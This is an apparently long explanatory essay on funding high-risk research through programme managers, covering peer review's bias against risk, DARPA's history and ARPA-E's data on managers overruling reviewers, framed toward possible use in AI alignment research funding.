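# Funding High-Risk Research Through Programme Managers, and Its Use for AI Alignment

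## How a funder run by programme managers works

Most public money for research reaches scientists through peer review, in which a funder invites proposals, outside experts score them, and the proposals with the best scores get the money. A much smaller group of funders instead hires technical experts, called programme managers, for three to five years. Each programme manager designs a research programme, chooses the teams that will carry it out and stops the projects that fail. The teams, called performers, may be in universities, companies or government laboratories. This approach is called the ARPA model after the first such funder, the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA), which the US Department of Defense created in 1958. The US Department of Energy copied it in ARPA-E, and other funders have since tried it in medicine and in AI alignment research, which aims to make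 AI systems do what their developers and users intend.

DARPA has roughly 100 programme managers and ARPA-E about 15, so a lot depends on the judgement of a few people. The argument for relying on so few starts with a criticism of peer review.

### Peer review and the complaint against it

In *NSF and DARPA as Models for Research Funding*, Piore, Colatat and Reynolds (2015) describe the standard procedure for funding research. A funder calls for proposals from a scholarly discipline, a panel from the same discipline ranks them, and the funder pays for them in rank order until the money runs out. Grant recipients file occasional reports and face little pressure to stick to their original plan.

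The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main public funder of biomedical research, uses a close variant, described in its *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026). At least three reviewers write critiques of each application and score its likely impact from 1 to 9. The panel then discusses roughly the better half of the applications, every member scores those, and the average becomes the final score. About half of the NIH's institutes used to set a cut-off score, the "payline", and fund most of the applications within it. NIH (2025) ended that practice from January 2026 and left the choice to institute directors. Several directors say in Adams, Aklin and colleagues (2026), *NIH Institute and Center Director Perspectives*, that they had never relied on scores alone. In August 2026 NIH proposed to stop reporting the average score and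 to sort applications into three broad categories instead.

Officials could already depart from the ranking. At the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of academic science outside medicine, a programme manager can fund a proposal out of order if a supervisor approves. Piore and colleagues found that NIH officials rarely used the equivalent power, and one official admitted that they were less bold about it than they liked to think.

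This procedure disfavours unusual ideas partly because of how marks are combined. Agencies typically use a simple average, according to *Choose Your Moments*, a working paper on peer review, and novel ideas seldom get high marks from every reviewer. Suppose five reviewers mark proposals out of ten. A solid proposal that gets five 7s averages 7. One that gets 10, 10, 9, 3 and 2 averages 6.8 and loses, although three of the five reviewers thought it outstanding. Committee discussion can make this worse. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, cite evidence that reviewers lower their marks after hearing a colleague's low opinion by more than they raise them after hearing a high one. Applicants adjust too. Several professors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) told Piore and colleagues that they asked NSF for money to do research already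 under way, then spent it on starting the next project.

The measurements support part of the complaint. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran a grant competition at a research university and randomly assigned evaluators to proposals, producing 2,130 pairings (*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, 2016). In an earlier paper on the experiment, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (2012), they reported that a proposal one standard deviation more novel ranked 4.5 percentile points lower on average. Doubts about feasibility accounted for less than half of that penalty.

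Azoulay and Greenblatt studied risk, which they distinguish from novelty. (The idea that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers was novel, but testing it was fairly simple.) They took 103,164 cycles of the NIH's standard research grant between 1980 and 2015 and checked which ones the agency renewed. Depending on how they measured risk, the NIH renewed the riskiest tenth between 9.5% and 24.4% less often than the safest tenth. It renewed more novel projects more often, the opposite of what the experiment would suggest. Both results may hold, since reviewers may judge a first proposal differently from a grant that has already produced papers, but the evidence on risk is clearer than the evidence on novelty. The renewal data are observational and include only projects that had already won funding once.

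Some penalty for risk may also be justified, since public funders have to answer for failures. But Azoulay and Greenblatt find that the penalty is sharper for new investigators, which weakens this defence because a funder knows least about them and so has the most to learn.

A funder may not have to get rid of review panels to support high-risk research. Piore and colleagues attribute the panels' conservatism to the way NSF runs its reviews. One professor who had sat on NSF panels insisted that he and his colleagues could rank high-risk work perfectly well if NSF told them to look for it. If he is right, new instructions to reviewers would do some of what programme managers are meant to do. The National Science Board (2026), which oversees NSF, sees expert review and strong programme managers as compatible. It calls competitive expert review the best way to award funds and also wants programme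 directors to have more power over decisions.

### The four elements

*Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) compares DARPA with ARPA-E and finds four features in both. All four researchers had taken part in a National Academies review of ARPA-E, so they know that agency first-hand.

The rest of the model depends on organisational flexibility. The agency is separate from its parent department's bureaucracy and has few layers of management. ARPA-E's director reports directly to the Secretary of Energy. Both agencies hire outside civil service rules, which lets them move quickly and pay more than other parts of government. They can also write contracts with unusual terms, for instance on who owns the resulting inventions.

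The agency's director sets a broad direction and can influence programmes by choosing whom to hire, but the programme manager works out what the programme should attempt.

Managers also have discretion over which projects to fund. DARPA's managers may consult experts, but they make the decision themselves. ARPA-E is more exposed politically, so it collects outside reviews, but it treats them as advice, and its managers often fund proposals that a ranking by score would have rejected. They can also shape the teams, for instance by introducing an academic group to a company that might eventually sell the result.

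A programme manager's discretion differs from political control over grants, which has also grown in the United States. In NPR's *These 6 charts show how NIH research funding has been reshaped* (2026), Jennifer Troyer, who oversaw grants at the NIH's genome institute until the end of 2025, said that awards she had signed came back blocked because the health department, the White House or its budget office had flagged them. An official who vetoes finished decisions has discretion, but doesn't build a programme or manage the projects afterwards.

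The last element is active management. An ARPA-style agency keeps the right to change a project's tasks, budget and targets while it runs, or to end it, whereas most public funders hand over the money and let researchers run their own work.

### One term at ARPA-E

A programme manager (ARPA-E's title is "program director") might arrive on a 36-month contract from a university, a company or elsewhere in government. The agency may have hired her with a field in mind, for example recruiting someone with experience in geology in the hope that she will explore geothermal energy. Piore and colleagues report that managers at DARPA tend to bring a particular technology with them and to be nearly obsessed with it.

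A programme manager devises her own programme. She spends up to 18 months visiting researchers, hosting workshops and looking for what the agency calls "white space", a need that others have neglected and where a targeted sum could make a difference. The programme must have a measurable goal. For example, a 2010 programme on electricity storage required every applicant to project a cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour, far below what storage cost at the time. Azoulay and colleagues note that the industry later adopted this figure as its benchmark.

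She then pitches the programme to the agency's leadership, who either accept it or tell her to keep exploring. Once they accept it, the agency issues a call for proposals. Her budget might be $30 million, enough for ten teams at about $3 million each. She reads the proposals and the reviewers' comments and considers the proposals as a set, often backing approaches that compete with one another. She has to defend her selection to the leadership before any team gets money.

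After that, the manager tracks each project against milestones, which are technical targets with dates. Every quarter the team reports its progress, and she can respond by extending a deadline, enlarging a budget, revising a target or cancelling the project. A missed milestone does not always lead to cancellation. DARPA's managers often set targets unrealistically high to provoke argument about what the technology can do, and academics told Piore and colleagues that the agency's auditors helped them explain why they had fallen short. The manager could then use the explanation to defend her programme internally.

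Projects typically last three years. If a programme manager spends half of her contract on design, she will leave before most of her projects finish and someone else will take them over, unless she stays longer than the minimum term.

### Why the terms are fixed

Azoulay and colleagues give two reasons for short terms. New people bring new ideas, and a spell at a prestigious agency can lead to a senior research post, which helps attract people who would never take a permanent government job.

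They count it as a problem that a programme's success or failure need not affect what the manager does next, but this may also be another advantage. A manager who will leave anyway has no career inside the agency to protect, and so has less reason to avoid risks or to keep a failing project alive. It does weaken accountability. Managers answer to the agency's director, who answers to Congress, but the person who designed a programme has usually left by the time anyone can judge it. Reputation partly makes up for this, since other researchers remember who ran a programme well. But it also gives managers a career to protect outside the agency, so how boldly they act may depend on whether their field admires an ambitious failure.

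When programme managers leave, the agency also loses what they learned. DARPA makes up for this with contractors. Piore and colleagues found that consulting firms with long ties to the agency supply staff who train new managers and advise them throughout their terms. Some of these advisers are former programme managers or performers. Because DARPA relies on contractors for continuity while its temporary managers hold the formal power, Piore and colleagues suspect that much of its celebrated flexibility is illusory. In *How Advanced Research Project Agencies Pick Their Programs*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Frank and Brown (2024) recommend that agencies of this type adopt a consistent form of post-mortem for each programme, recording what worked and what did not. A funder that expects most projects to fail needs such a record more than most, because without it the next manager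 may repeat the same failure.

Three-year terms for programme managers are a long-standing custom, but there is little evidence that they work better than terms of five or seven years. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that existing agencies try different lengths and compare the results.

### Does it work only as a bundle?

Azoulay and colleagues also propose that the four elements reinforce one another, so a funder that copies only one or two will get less than a proportionate share of the benefit. Discretion tends to produce a riskier set of projects, and the power to cancel limits what the bad ones cost. A funder that adopts discretion without the power to cancel takes on the risk and has to keep funding projects that are failing. Staffing is another argument for combining the elements, because people talented enough to design a programme will expect to choose its projects and run them.

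This reasoning is plausible but untested, and Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet studied these interactions in research funding. DARPA's history gives some reason to doubt it, because the agency has not always managed projects closely. In the 1960s and 1990s it focused more on choosing the right people, while some later directors insisted on strict milestones. If the model depended on close management, the periods of looser management should have produced worse results, but Azoulay and colleagues don't compare the two kinds of period. Whether close management is necessary matters to anyone with a small budget who wants to adopt only part of the model.

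### Where the model fits

Even its admirers do not recommend the model for all research. Azoulay and colleagues set three conditions for a suitable field.

The model needs a mission that breaks down into measurable goals. They doubt that the NIH's BRAIN Initiative would qualify, since it aims to revolutionise the understanding of the human brain and there is no practical way to measure that understanding. Without a measure, a manager cannot write a milestone and has no clear ground for stopping a project. Anyone applying the model to a new field, including alignment research, has to say what the teams would be measured on. Frank and Brown describe a similar requirement as a search for "Goldilocks" problems, which are hard enough to lie at the frontier of knowledge but give a clear sign of success or failure within a limited time.

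The technology should also already exist but be little explored. Azoulay and colleagues describe progress as an S-shaped curve of performance against effort, with gains that start small, grow large and then taper off. The programme-manager model suits technologies at the bottom of the curve, where a few years of concentrated work might show which approaches will improve. It doesn't suit pure science with no intended use, or refining a mature product.

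Finally, the field must have some barrier that keeps private money away. A new energy technology may need a large demonstration plant before it earns anything, and then has to compete with established suppliers immediately. Secrecy rules may stop a firm that develops a product for the military from selling it to anyone else. The case for an ARPA-style agency is weaker in fields such as drug development, where a start-up can take a compound through early trials and then sell itself to a larger company.

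Azoulay and colleagues sort funders of ambitious research by who comes up with the idea and who controls the project once it starts. An ARPA-style agency does both. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American medical charity, picks scientists and leaves both to them. The Gates Foundation chooses the problem, then lets researchers explore it freely. Venture capitalists wait for others to bring ideas but involve themselves closely in carrying them out.

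The Howard Hughes Medical Institute takes the opposite approach and gives its scientists a lot of freedom. They publish more high-impact papers than similarly qualified scientists on NIH grants. If freedom helps researchers explore, quarterly reviews and milestones should hold them back. Azoulay and colleagues accept that this is a real loss, but argue that in the ARPA model the programme manager does the exploring, by trying out directions, tolerating failure across the programme and dropping what does not work. If they are right, the model depends almost entirely on hiring managers who want to explore and know enough to do it well.

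## DARPA: the original agency

DARPA has worked in several ways since 1958, so anyone who wants to copy it has to choose a version. The office behind its most famous success, the forerunner of the internet, set many of its goals from the top, although people now think of DARPA as a place where programme managers set their own goals.

### From Sputnik to the computing office

When the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, many Americans blamed the rivalry between their own armed services for letting the Soviets reach space first. President Eisenhower's administration founded ARPA in February 1958 to overcome that rivalry and prevent further surprises. Fuchs recounts in *Rethinking the Role of the State in Technology Development* that ARPA spent its first two years overseeing space projects, then lost them to NASA and the armed services and had to find another purpose.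 It then turned to missile defence, the detection of nuclear tests and new materials. It took up military ideas that nobody else would develop, carried them as far as proof of concept and tried to hand them on.

Jack Ruina, an electrical engineering professor who became director in 1961, gave office directors and programme managers the independence the agency is known for. He cared more about scientific merit than about immediate military use. He encouraged his staff to use all the flexibility that Department of Defense rules allowed, including budgets that did not expire at year's end, contracts awarded without competition and unsolicited proposals.

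The Information Processing Techniques Office, which funded computing, took full advantage of this freedom. Gilliam (2025), drawing on interviews with former staff and a book by the historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, finds in *A Note on the Changing Faces of (D)ARPA* that the office's vision usually came from its director. J. C. R. Licklider, an early head of the office, wanted computers that many people could use at once and hoped to connect them in a network. Some managers under him and his successors pursued their own ideas, but more carried out someone else's and were free to decide how.

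The office gave much of its money as large block grants to a few university departments, including those at MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Utah. The grants paid for specific requests from ARPA, and the departments could spend the rest on their own interests. This is closer to how the Howard Hughes Medical Institute backs scientists than to management by quarterly reviews and milestones. Other departments complained that the office had overlooked them.

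The agency as a whole may have been less centralised than its computing office. In *Some Questions about the DARPA Model*, Windham describes decision-making at DARPA as mostly "bottom-up", with the director naming broad areas and programme managers proposing work within them. Gilliam thinks managers with their own visions produce more unusual ideas, but a director with one vision can ensure that somebody works on an approach no manager would have chosen.

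### Choosing a team for the ARPANET

The internet grew out of the ARPANET, a network linking computers at different research sites. Larry Roberts pursued the ARPANET at the computing office without a specific military request. He and his colleagues assumed that a breakthrough in communication would help the armed forces somehow.

The computing office often chose its contractors informally. A manager might telephone a researcher, agree on a project and then receive a proposal he had in effect already approved. For the ARPANET, however, the office held a competition, which the engineering firm BBN won. Robert Kahn, who later directed the office, helped with BBN's bid.

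Frank Heart, who led BBN's work on the project, explained in 1990 why he thought it had succeeded where so many government computer systems had failed. In a typical purchase, he said, officials who know nothing about the technology write a long list of requirements and accept the lowest bid, which often comes from the firm that understands the problem least. Heart wanted officials who understood the technology well enough to pick the right group even at a higher price, and who would stay close to the work as the design developed. His colleague Alexander McKenzie remembered being free to choose a Honeywell computer because it was good enough, without a competition that would have added about three months. BBN had the network installed and running nine months after it won the contract.

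Both men worked for the winning firm and were speaking about twenty years later, so their accounts are more reliable on how ARPA managed the project than on whether a rival would have done worse. But if they are right, the competition did no harm, because the officials judging it knew the subject.

### The demand for military relevance

The Vietnam War made military funding of universities contentious, and in 1970 Congress barred the armed forces from funding research without a "direct or apparent relationship" to a military function. The rule, known as the Mansfield Amendment, did not last long, but it changed how ARPA behaved. Roberts recalled having to produce far more paperwork and fund more development alongside research so he could defend the mix. The agency found extra money for this and did not cut his budget for basic research. It added "Defense" to its name in 1972.

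George Heilmeier, director from 1975 to 1977, went further. He thought the agency had drifted from its mission and mockingly called it "NSF West". Every proposal now had to answer six questions:

- What are the limits of current practice?
- What is the current state of the technology?
- What is new about the idea?
- How would one measure success?
- What are the milestones and "mid-term exams"?
- How will the agency know that the work is making progress?

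None of these questions was new to DARPA, according to Gilliam, but Heilmeier insisted on thorough answers. Managers found it harder to fund exploratory work whose uses were still unclear.

DARPA's inflation-adjusted funding fell steadily from 1970 to 1976. By 1979 a new director, Robert Fossum, wanted Kahn to run the computing office, and Kahn agreed on condition that DARPA spend more on basic computing research. By 1982 the office's budget had risen to $82 million.

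Yerger (2024), in *A Case Study on DARPA*, argues that the agency's autonomy is inherently unstable, because military contractors want to steer its research and taxpayers want checks on how it spends their money. The 1970s fit his argument well, but Kahn's bargain shows that the agency can regain lost autonomy, at least when its director wants to restore it.

### What the procurement laws changed

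Former staff and contractors often date the end of the old DARPA to 1984, when the Competition in Contracting Act came into effect. The agency now had to put far more of its contracts out to competition. It also had to publish a notice of any purchase above $10,000 and wait thirty days for bids before negotiating.

The limits on contact between officials and potential contractors did more damage than the delays. Programme managers had worked out what was possible by talking to researchers, and had often settled a project's outline before anyone wrote a contract. Under the new law, the same conversations could look like collusion. Roland and Shiman conclude that the job became "harder and less enjoyable", though not impossible. Funding a promising idea, which had once taken days or weeks, increasingly took months.

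Managers disagreed about how much this mattered. Paul Losleben had twice his previous budget but felt he was accomplishing less, because he could no longer shape a programme with the research community. Ronald Ohlander, whose budget had risen from $14 million to $55 million, thought the extra money created more opportunities than the paperwork prevented.

DARPA also found ways round the rules. Stephen Squires, who worked there, devised a looser kind of call that let researchers propose their own approaches to a broad problem. It developed into the "broad agency announcement" that DARPA still uses. According to Azoulay and colleagues, DARPA's freedom to write unusual contracts lets a manager commit millions of dollars practically overnight.

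A funder that hires experts for their contacts loses much of the benefit if it then restricts whom they may talk to. The 1984 law had this drawback, even though the people who complained most about it were those it inconvenienced, and the informal system had suited researchers whom the managers already knew.

### Strategic Computing

The Strategic Computing Initiative, DARPA's attempt to develop machine intelligence, ran from 1983 to 1993 and had disappointing results. Azoulay and colleagues believe that Roland and Shiman, who wrote its history, are the only academics ever to have had access to the agency's internal archives. As a result, outsiders know more about this initiative than about most of DARPA's successful programmes.

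Kahn thought computers would have to become about a thousand times more powerful before they could run real AI applications. He saw three ways to achieve this: better chips, machines that carried out many operations in parallel, and new software for computers that did not exist yet. He considered parallel machines the most promising and the software unlikely to succeed, but he funded all three because he thought the goal was too important to leave any of them untried.

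DARPA also wanted applications that the armed forces could see working. Clinton Kelly and others at the agency planned a self-driving reconnaissance vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage battles. They then gave the projects to programme managers who had not come up with them.

The Army showed little interest in the vehicle, but DARPA's staff believed the Army would want one after seeing it drive. DARPA chose the aerospace company Martin Marietta to build the vehicle and paid university researchers to develop the computer vision.

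Martin Marietta had little interest in using new technology. It pressed DARPA to define intermediate benchmarks and then met them with as little advanced technology as it could. Many of the university researchers cared more about algorithms that were interesting in themselves than about making a vehicle drive, and their software often failed when engineers installed it on a real machine.

Ohlander, who managed the vision research, might once have settled this in advance by meeting everyone to agree who would do what. After 1984 he could still bring researchers together to help write the plan, but the potential contractors were legally competitors, so he could not discuss their individual roles. Gilliam thinks the new rules made the problems worse but does not claim they caused them. University laboratories were also moving towards basic research at the time, and companies were becoming less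 ambitious in their own research.

DARPA had split the vision programme into two phases, which let it drop contractors fairly easily after two years. At the end of the first phase, it dropped Martin Marietta and scrapped the original project. The work continued at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, which had people who cared about both the research and the engineering. The institute became DARPA's main partner on autonomous vehicles.

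Martin Marietta had been meeting its milestones, so DARPA must have judged it on something else. Milestones are supposed to help a manager decide when to stop a project, but here they showed the contractor the least it had to do. DARPA needed people who could see that the company was meeting its milestones without advancing the technology.

The Air Force was keen on the fighter pilot's assistant, but the pressure for results harmed the project. It was making good technical progress until DARPA pushed for a mature prototype. Its manager thought the push had forced his team to build a less intelligent system than it could have built with more time. Gilliam suspects the same pressure was for the best on the vehicle project, because it gave Carnegie Mellon's engineers a chance to prove themselves.

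The initiative did not produce machine intelligence, and the vehicle project fell short of its aims. But the initiative left behind a strong group working on self-driving vehicles, which DARPA found partly because it had first funded the wrong contractor.

### Tether's reviews and the agency today

Tony Tether became director in June 2001 and set out to bring DARPA's research closer to military use. He tied continued funding to "go/no-go" reviews, in which a team had to show a specified technical result, typically within six to nine months. Many calls for proposals no longer let universities or start-ups lead a project, so they had to join teams run by established companies. DARPA's overall budget stayed about the same, but the universities' share fell by nearly half.

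Tether often required managers to get one of the armed services to promise in writing to keep funding a technology if it met its targets. Computing researchers complained that the old DARPA was dead. But Gilliam points out that one of the agency's most ambitious programmes, on artificial arms controlled through the nervous system, flourished under Tether because the need for it was clear in wartime.

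Today DARPA has six technical offices and a budget of $4.322 billion for the 2026 fiscal year, and the President has requested $5.039 billion for 2027. The agency's website does not list the current number of programme managers. Grayson (2020), then head of one of DARPA's offices, gave a figure of roughly 100 in *DARPA's Innovation Model*, when the annual budget was about $3.5 billion. If that figure still holds, each manager oversees an average of more than $40 million a year.

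Joshua Elliott, who managed programmes at DARPA from 2017 to 2023, described the job in Statecraft's *How to Run Good DARPA Programs*. Candidates pitch a practice programme at their interview, though he reckoned that nine times out of ten they end up running a different one. After approving a programme and its teams, the leadership mostly reviews the work once a year, but Elliott held working calls with his teams several times a week and gatherings of up to 200 people every six months.

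Elliott also changed course when better methods appeared. One of his programmes had spent $10 million to $12 million over four years on older methods of extracting causal relationships from text. When large language models arrived, he replaced most of that work with one, which did as well or better on the first attempt. He called this a technical failure on his part, since he had not seen how fast the field was moving. Elliott could switch methods for a whole programme, while the recipient of an ordinary grant could have done so only for their own project.

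DARPA's independence may be narrowing again. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, placed the agency in a group of innovation offices led by the department's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Realigns Innovation Offices*. Michael told senators in May that he had consolidated the offices under his leadership to reduce duplication, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities* (2026). He has also cut the department's list of critical technologies from fourteen to six. It is too early to tell whether these changes will affect what programme managers choose to fund. But Yerger warns that in a small agency whose managers are all closely aligned with the director, outsiders who gain influence over the director can redirect everything.

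### Programme managers as connectors

Fuchs argues that DARPA's managers have played much the same role under very different directors, connecting researchers who would otherwise work separately. She interviewed more than fifty people involved in four semiconductor technologies that one DARPA office supported between 1992 and 2008.

Her clearest example concerns silicon-germanium, a material for faster chips. In the 1990s a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, showed a programme manager a graph suggesting that the material's electrical properties changed predictably with the amount of germanium. The graph had two data points. The manager said two points weren't enough to justify a programme and asked for a third. The researcher faxed it the next day and got a small grant. The manager then called a scientist at IBM, learned that he was exploring the same effect, and gave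 him about $2 million. A third scientist, who had founded a start-up, was working on the same material.

At first the manager may have been the only person who knew what all three scientists were doing. Leading scientists tend to guard their early results, but DARPA requires the people it funds to present their work to one another at workshops. Two of the three had never published or patented anything together, and the workshops let each see the other's research.

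DARPA's funding also signalled to others that an idea was promising. The manager believed that it persuaded IBM to invest its own funds, and a professor told Fuchs that NSF grants tended to come in a "second wave" after DARPA had backed an idea. Managers encouraged competition as well as agreement. The same manager funded IBM and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to pursue competing chip designs, and both succeeded.

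Under Tether, managers still looked for promising ideas, funded several groups and brought them together, but the groups were now mostly teams led by established companies. One company told Fuchs that it did not look beyond six months and needed someone who could look ten years ahead. A professor who had attended the workshops complained that the companies were "all doing the same thing", though he may have been describing the same coordination that the companies valued.

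This account explains why the 1984 restrictions did so much harm, and why DARPA wants managers who already know their field. But both of the 1990s technologies that Fuchs studied ended up in commercial chips, so her cases cannot show how often similar efforts failed. Azoulay and colleagues, who include Fuchs, cite some independent support from a study of MIT researchers, which found that those funded by DARPA were more likely to form new collaborations than those funded by other agencies. However, DARPA may choose people who are already open to working with others.

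### Do managers favour people they know?

A manager who finds projects through personal contacts may also favour those contacts. Yerger suspects that short terms make managers bolder but do not stop them from preferring familiar names, and that this preference directs money to researchers with established reputations.

*DARPA's Role in Financing Innovation* (Ebrahimi, Musacchio and Nandy, 2025) tests the charge of favouritism directly. It matches DARPA's payments for 2012–2019, obtained through freedom of information requests, with managers' careers and with patents. The paper is on a public website, but it is a draft marked preliminary and not for circulation, so the results could change.

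A grantee is "connected" if a DARPA programme manager who handled its funding had previously worked or studied there. For example, the private company Kitware became connected in 2018, when DARPA funded it for a project under Matt Turek, who had worked at Kitware from 2007 to 2017.

Connected grantees made up about 37% of the sample. They received an average of $15.9 million to $19.9 million each, depending on the period, compared with $3.2 million to $4.6 million for the others. Most of that gap is because connected grantees had more projects. They received around $5 million per project throughout, while the others received $9.0 million per project in 2012–2016 and $4.7 million in 2017–2019. After adjusting for the year, the manager and the type of programme, Ebrahimi and colleagues estimate that connected grantees received 28% more a year.

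The connected grantees produced more patents than the others, and other inventors cited those patents more often, whereas one would expect them to perform worse if managers were simply rewarding friends. The difference shrank but remained when Ebrahimi and colleagues counted only patents from the same industry as the DARPA project. It also remained when they accounted for each grantee's earlier patents and whether DARPA had funded it before. They conclude that managers know things about their former employers that an outsider could not learn from a track record. The effect was strongest for privately held companies, which disclose the least about themselves.

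They also found that grantees that became connected while already working on another DARPA project did no better on that project than anyone else, which suggests that these grantees were not just better innovators in general.

These results are evidence against the crudest form of favouritism, in which managers fund weak former employers, but this evidence cannot settle the wider charge.

Patents are a poor measure of what DARPA is trying to buy. Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that some of the agency's most valuable work may be secret, so they also looked at later defence contracts. They found that connected grantees won 11% to 26% more contracts, though not larger ones after controlling for past performance. But personal connections might help a company win defence contracts too.

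It is also hard to tell which patents came from DARPA's money. The average grantee in the sample had applied for 654 patents, and matching them to a project by industry will include many that the company would have filed anyway. Connected grantees also received more money, and the main comparisons don't adjust for the size of the current award, so the larger awards may explain some of the extra patents.

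The definition of "connected" is another difficulty, because a grantee keeps the label on later projects, even under managers who never worked there. Success on those projects is therefore weak evidence that a manager used inside knowledge to choose well.

Most importantly, the data cover only the organisations that DARPA funded. A manager could fund a former employer that does good work and still have rejected an unconnected applicant that would have done better. Checking for this would require the rejected proposals and a way to judge them. The concern is greatest for the twenty largest recipients, which received about half of DARPA's money. Among them, connected grantees were no better at producing patents than the average grantee outside the top twenty.

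### The military customer and the famous successes

DARPA's success may depend on advantages that other funders lack, even if its managers choose well. Elliott says the most obvious one is a built-in customer with "very deep pockets". If a DARPA project produces something useful, the armed forces can pay to develop it further and then buy it. He adds that the military gives DARPA a clear mission, which helps managers decide which risks to take. People involved in HSARPA, the Department of Homeland Security's version of DARPA, told him that it collapsed in large part because it lacked such a mission.

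DARPA's history partly answers this objection. The military did not ask for the ARPANET, and the Army barely wanted the self-driving vehicle, but DARPA went ahead with it. Silicon-germanium succeeded because IBM saw a commercial use for it. In these cases the agency acted more like a funder with a general interest in a technology than like a supplier to the armed forces.

Even so, someone had to be willing to take over when DARPA stopped paying. A funder outside defence has to find such a partner for itself. In alignment research, many results would be useful only if AI developers adopted them, and a funder cannot make them do so.

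Critics also object that people choose DARPA's examples after the fact. The agency's usual list of achievements includes the internet, stealth aircraft, small GPS receivers and early investments in mRNA vaccines. But the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2020) adds that DARPA paid for research in the 1970s into whether spies could use telepathy, and that it funded a "mechanical elephant" for transport in the Vietnamese jungle. One of the agency's directors called the elephant a "damn fool" project and cancelled it before Congress could look into it.

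A handful of successes also means little without the total cost. According to a later edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency*, the agency's budget stayed fairly steady at about $3.5 billion a year, in 2021 dollars, between 1996 and 2021. That totals roughly $90 billion, and the internet and stealth aircraft both date from before 1996.

Azoulay and colleagues reply that the returns to innovation are extremely uneven, so one great success can make up for many failures. Politicians have to decide whether to renew a funder before anyone can measure how often it finds a one-in-a-million idea. Azoulay and colleagues are right that a list of failures proves little against DARPA, but by the same reasoning a list of successes is weak evidence in its favour, because a worse funder with as much money and time might also have had a few.

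Elliott's comments show how hard it is to agree on what counts as a failure. He said that DARPA would not be taking enough risks if no programmes failed, but also that very few fail completely, since most advance their field in some way. By that standard Strategic Computing was a partial success, but almost any programme would be.

A fairer test would compare the projects managers chose with those reviewers would have chosen, which would require the funder's internal records. As of 2018, Azoulay and colleagues knew of only one quantitative study that had used such records from an ARPA-style agency, and it was about ARPA-E.

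## ARPA-E: choosing against the reviewers and stopping projects early

ARPA-E has outside experts score every full proposal, but its programme managers can overrule them, so its records can be used to compare the managers' choices directly with the reviewers'. DARPA's managers can choose without collecting scores, so there is no ranking to compare with their choices.

Goldstein and Kearney made this comparison for the agency's first six years in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (2024). Both had worked with Azoulay on the paper about the ARPA model. They collected the data as consultants for the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), which Congress had ordered. Kearney also works for an investment firm that backs some ARPA-E companies. The study is a working paper and has not been peer reviewed.

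### From concept paper to project

Most ARPA-E competitions have two rounds. Applicants first send a short concept paper, which outside experts review. The agency then encourages a minority of applicants to write a full proposal. According to the National Academies, ARPA-E had received 10,227 concept papers by the end of 2015 and encouraged 19% of them. It selected 24% of the full proposals, for an overall success rate of about 5%. The rate was about 11% in programmes with a defined target and 2% in the open calls, which the agency holds roughly every three years for ideas that fit no existing programme.

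A new set of reviewers scores each full proposal from 1 to 5 on likely impact, technical merit, the team's qualifications and the management plan. In most programmes the first three count for 30% each and the management plan for 10%. Applicants can reply to the reviewers' comments. The programme manager then recommends a set of projects to the agency's director, who almost always agrees. If the manager has a conflict of interest over a proposal, a colleague handles that proposal.

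BEEST, a 2010 programme on batteries for electric cars, followed this process. Lithium-ion battery systems then cost $800 to $1,200 per kilowatt-hour. BEEST aimed for $250 or less, with a battery that stored more than 200 watt-hours per kilogram and 300 per litre. The targets did not specify a design, so teams could work on new anode materials, new manufacturing processes or batteries without lithium. ARPA-E set aside $35 million and funded ten teams from companies, universities and national laboratories. Goldstein and Kearney have scores for 74 full BEEST proposals, although their data list nine winners, not ten.

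### How often managers overrule the reviewers

To measure discretion, Goldstein and Kearney worked out which proposals would have won if the agency had chosen by score alone. BEEST's manager chose nine proposals, so the cut-off would be the ninth-highest average score. A chosen proposal that scored below the cut-off is "promoted", and a rejected proposal that scored above it is "demoted".

They examined 1,216 full proposals submitted between 2009 and 2015, with an average of three reviews each. They left out the open calls, where several managers decide together. Managers selected 31% of the proposals. By the end of 2015, 165 of the resulting projects had finished and had cost ARPA-E $393 million. Of these 165 projects, 55% were promoted.

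If managers had followed the ranking exactly, none of the projects would count as promoted, whereas if they had chosen at random, about 69% would, which is the share of proposals they turned down. By this measure, their choices were closer to random selection than to the reviewers' ranking. Still, each extra point in a proposal's average score raised its chance of selection by 19 percentage points, compared with 47 under strict ranking.

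The National Academies give a similar overall figure of 49%, ranging from about 30% in some programmes to 91% in another. This figure comes from an earlier analysis by the same two consultants, so it is not independent confirmation.

The word "promoted" can make managers sound more defiant than they were. If one of three reviewers changes a score by one point, the average moves by a third of a point, so a proposal just below the cutoff may be practically tied with one just above it.

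Managers also have to choose a balanced set of projects. Suppose the five highest-scoring battery proposals all rely on the same anode material. A manager who wants to try other designs will reject some of them and fund lower-scoring proposals instead, even if she agrees with every score. Reviewers can't do this because each sees only a few proposals.

As a stricter test, Goldstein and Kearney also ranked the proposals by their lowest mark and by their highest. Of the finished projects, 28% fell below the line on all three rankings, so the agency would not have funded them if it had followed any of the three.

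### When disagreement is a good sign

Suppose one proposal gets marks of 4, 4 and 4, and another gets 5, 5 and 1. The first ranks higher if the agency uses the average mark (4 against 3.67) or the lowest mark, but the second ranks higher if it uses the highest.

A project that will probably fail can still be the better choice if its success would be worth enough. Suppose an agency is choosing between two projects that each cost $3 million. The first has an 80% chance of producing a modest improvement worth $5 million, so its average value is $4 million. The second has only a 25% chance of working but would be worth $24 million if it did, so its average value is $6 million and the agency should choose it. If the second project's success would be worth only $12 million, its average value would fall to $3 million and the agency should choose the first.

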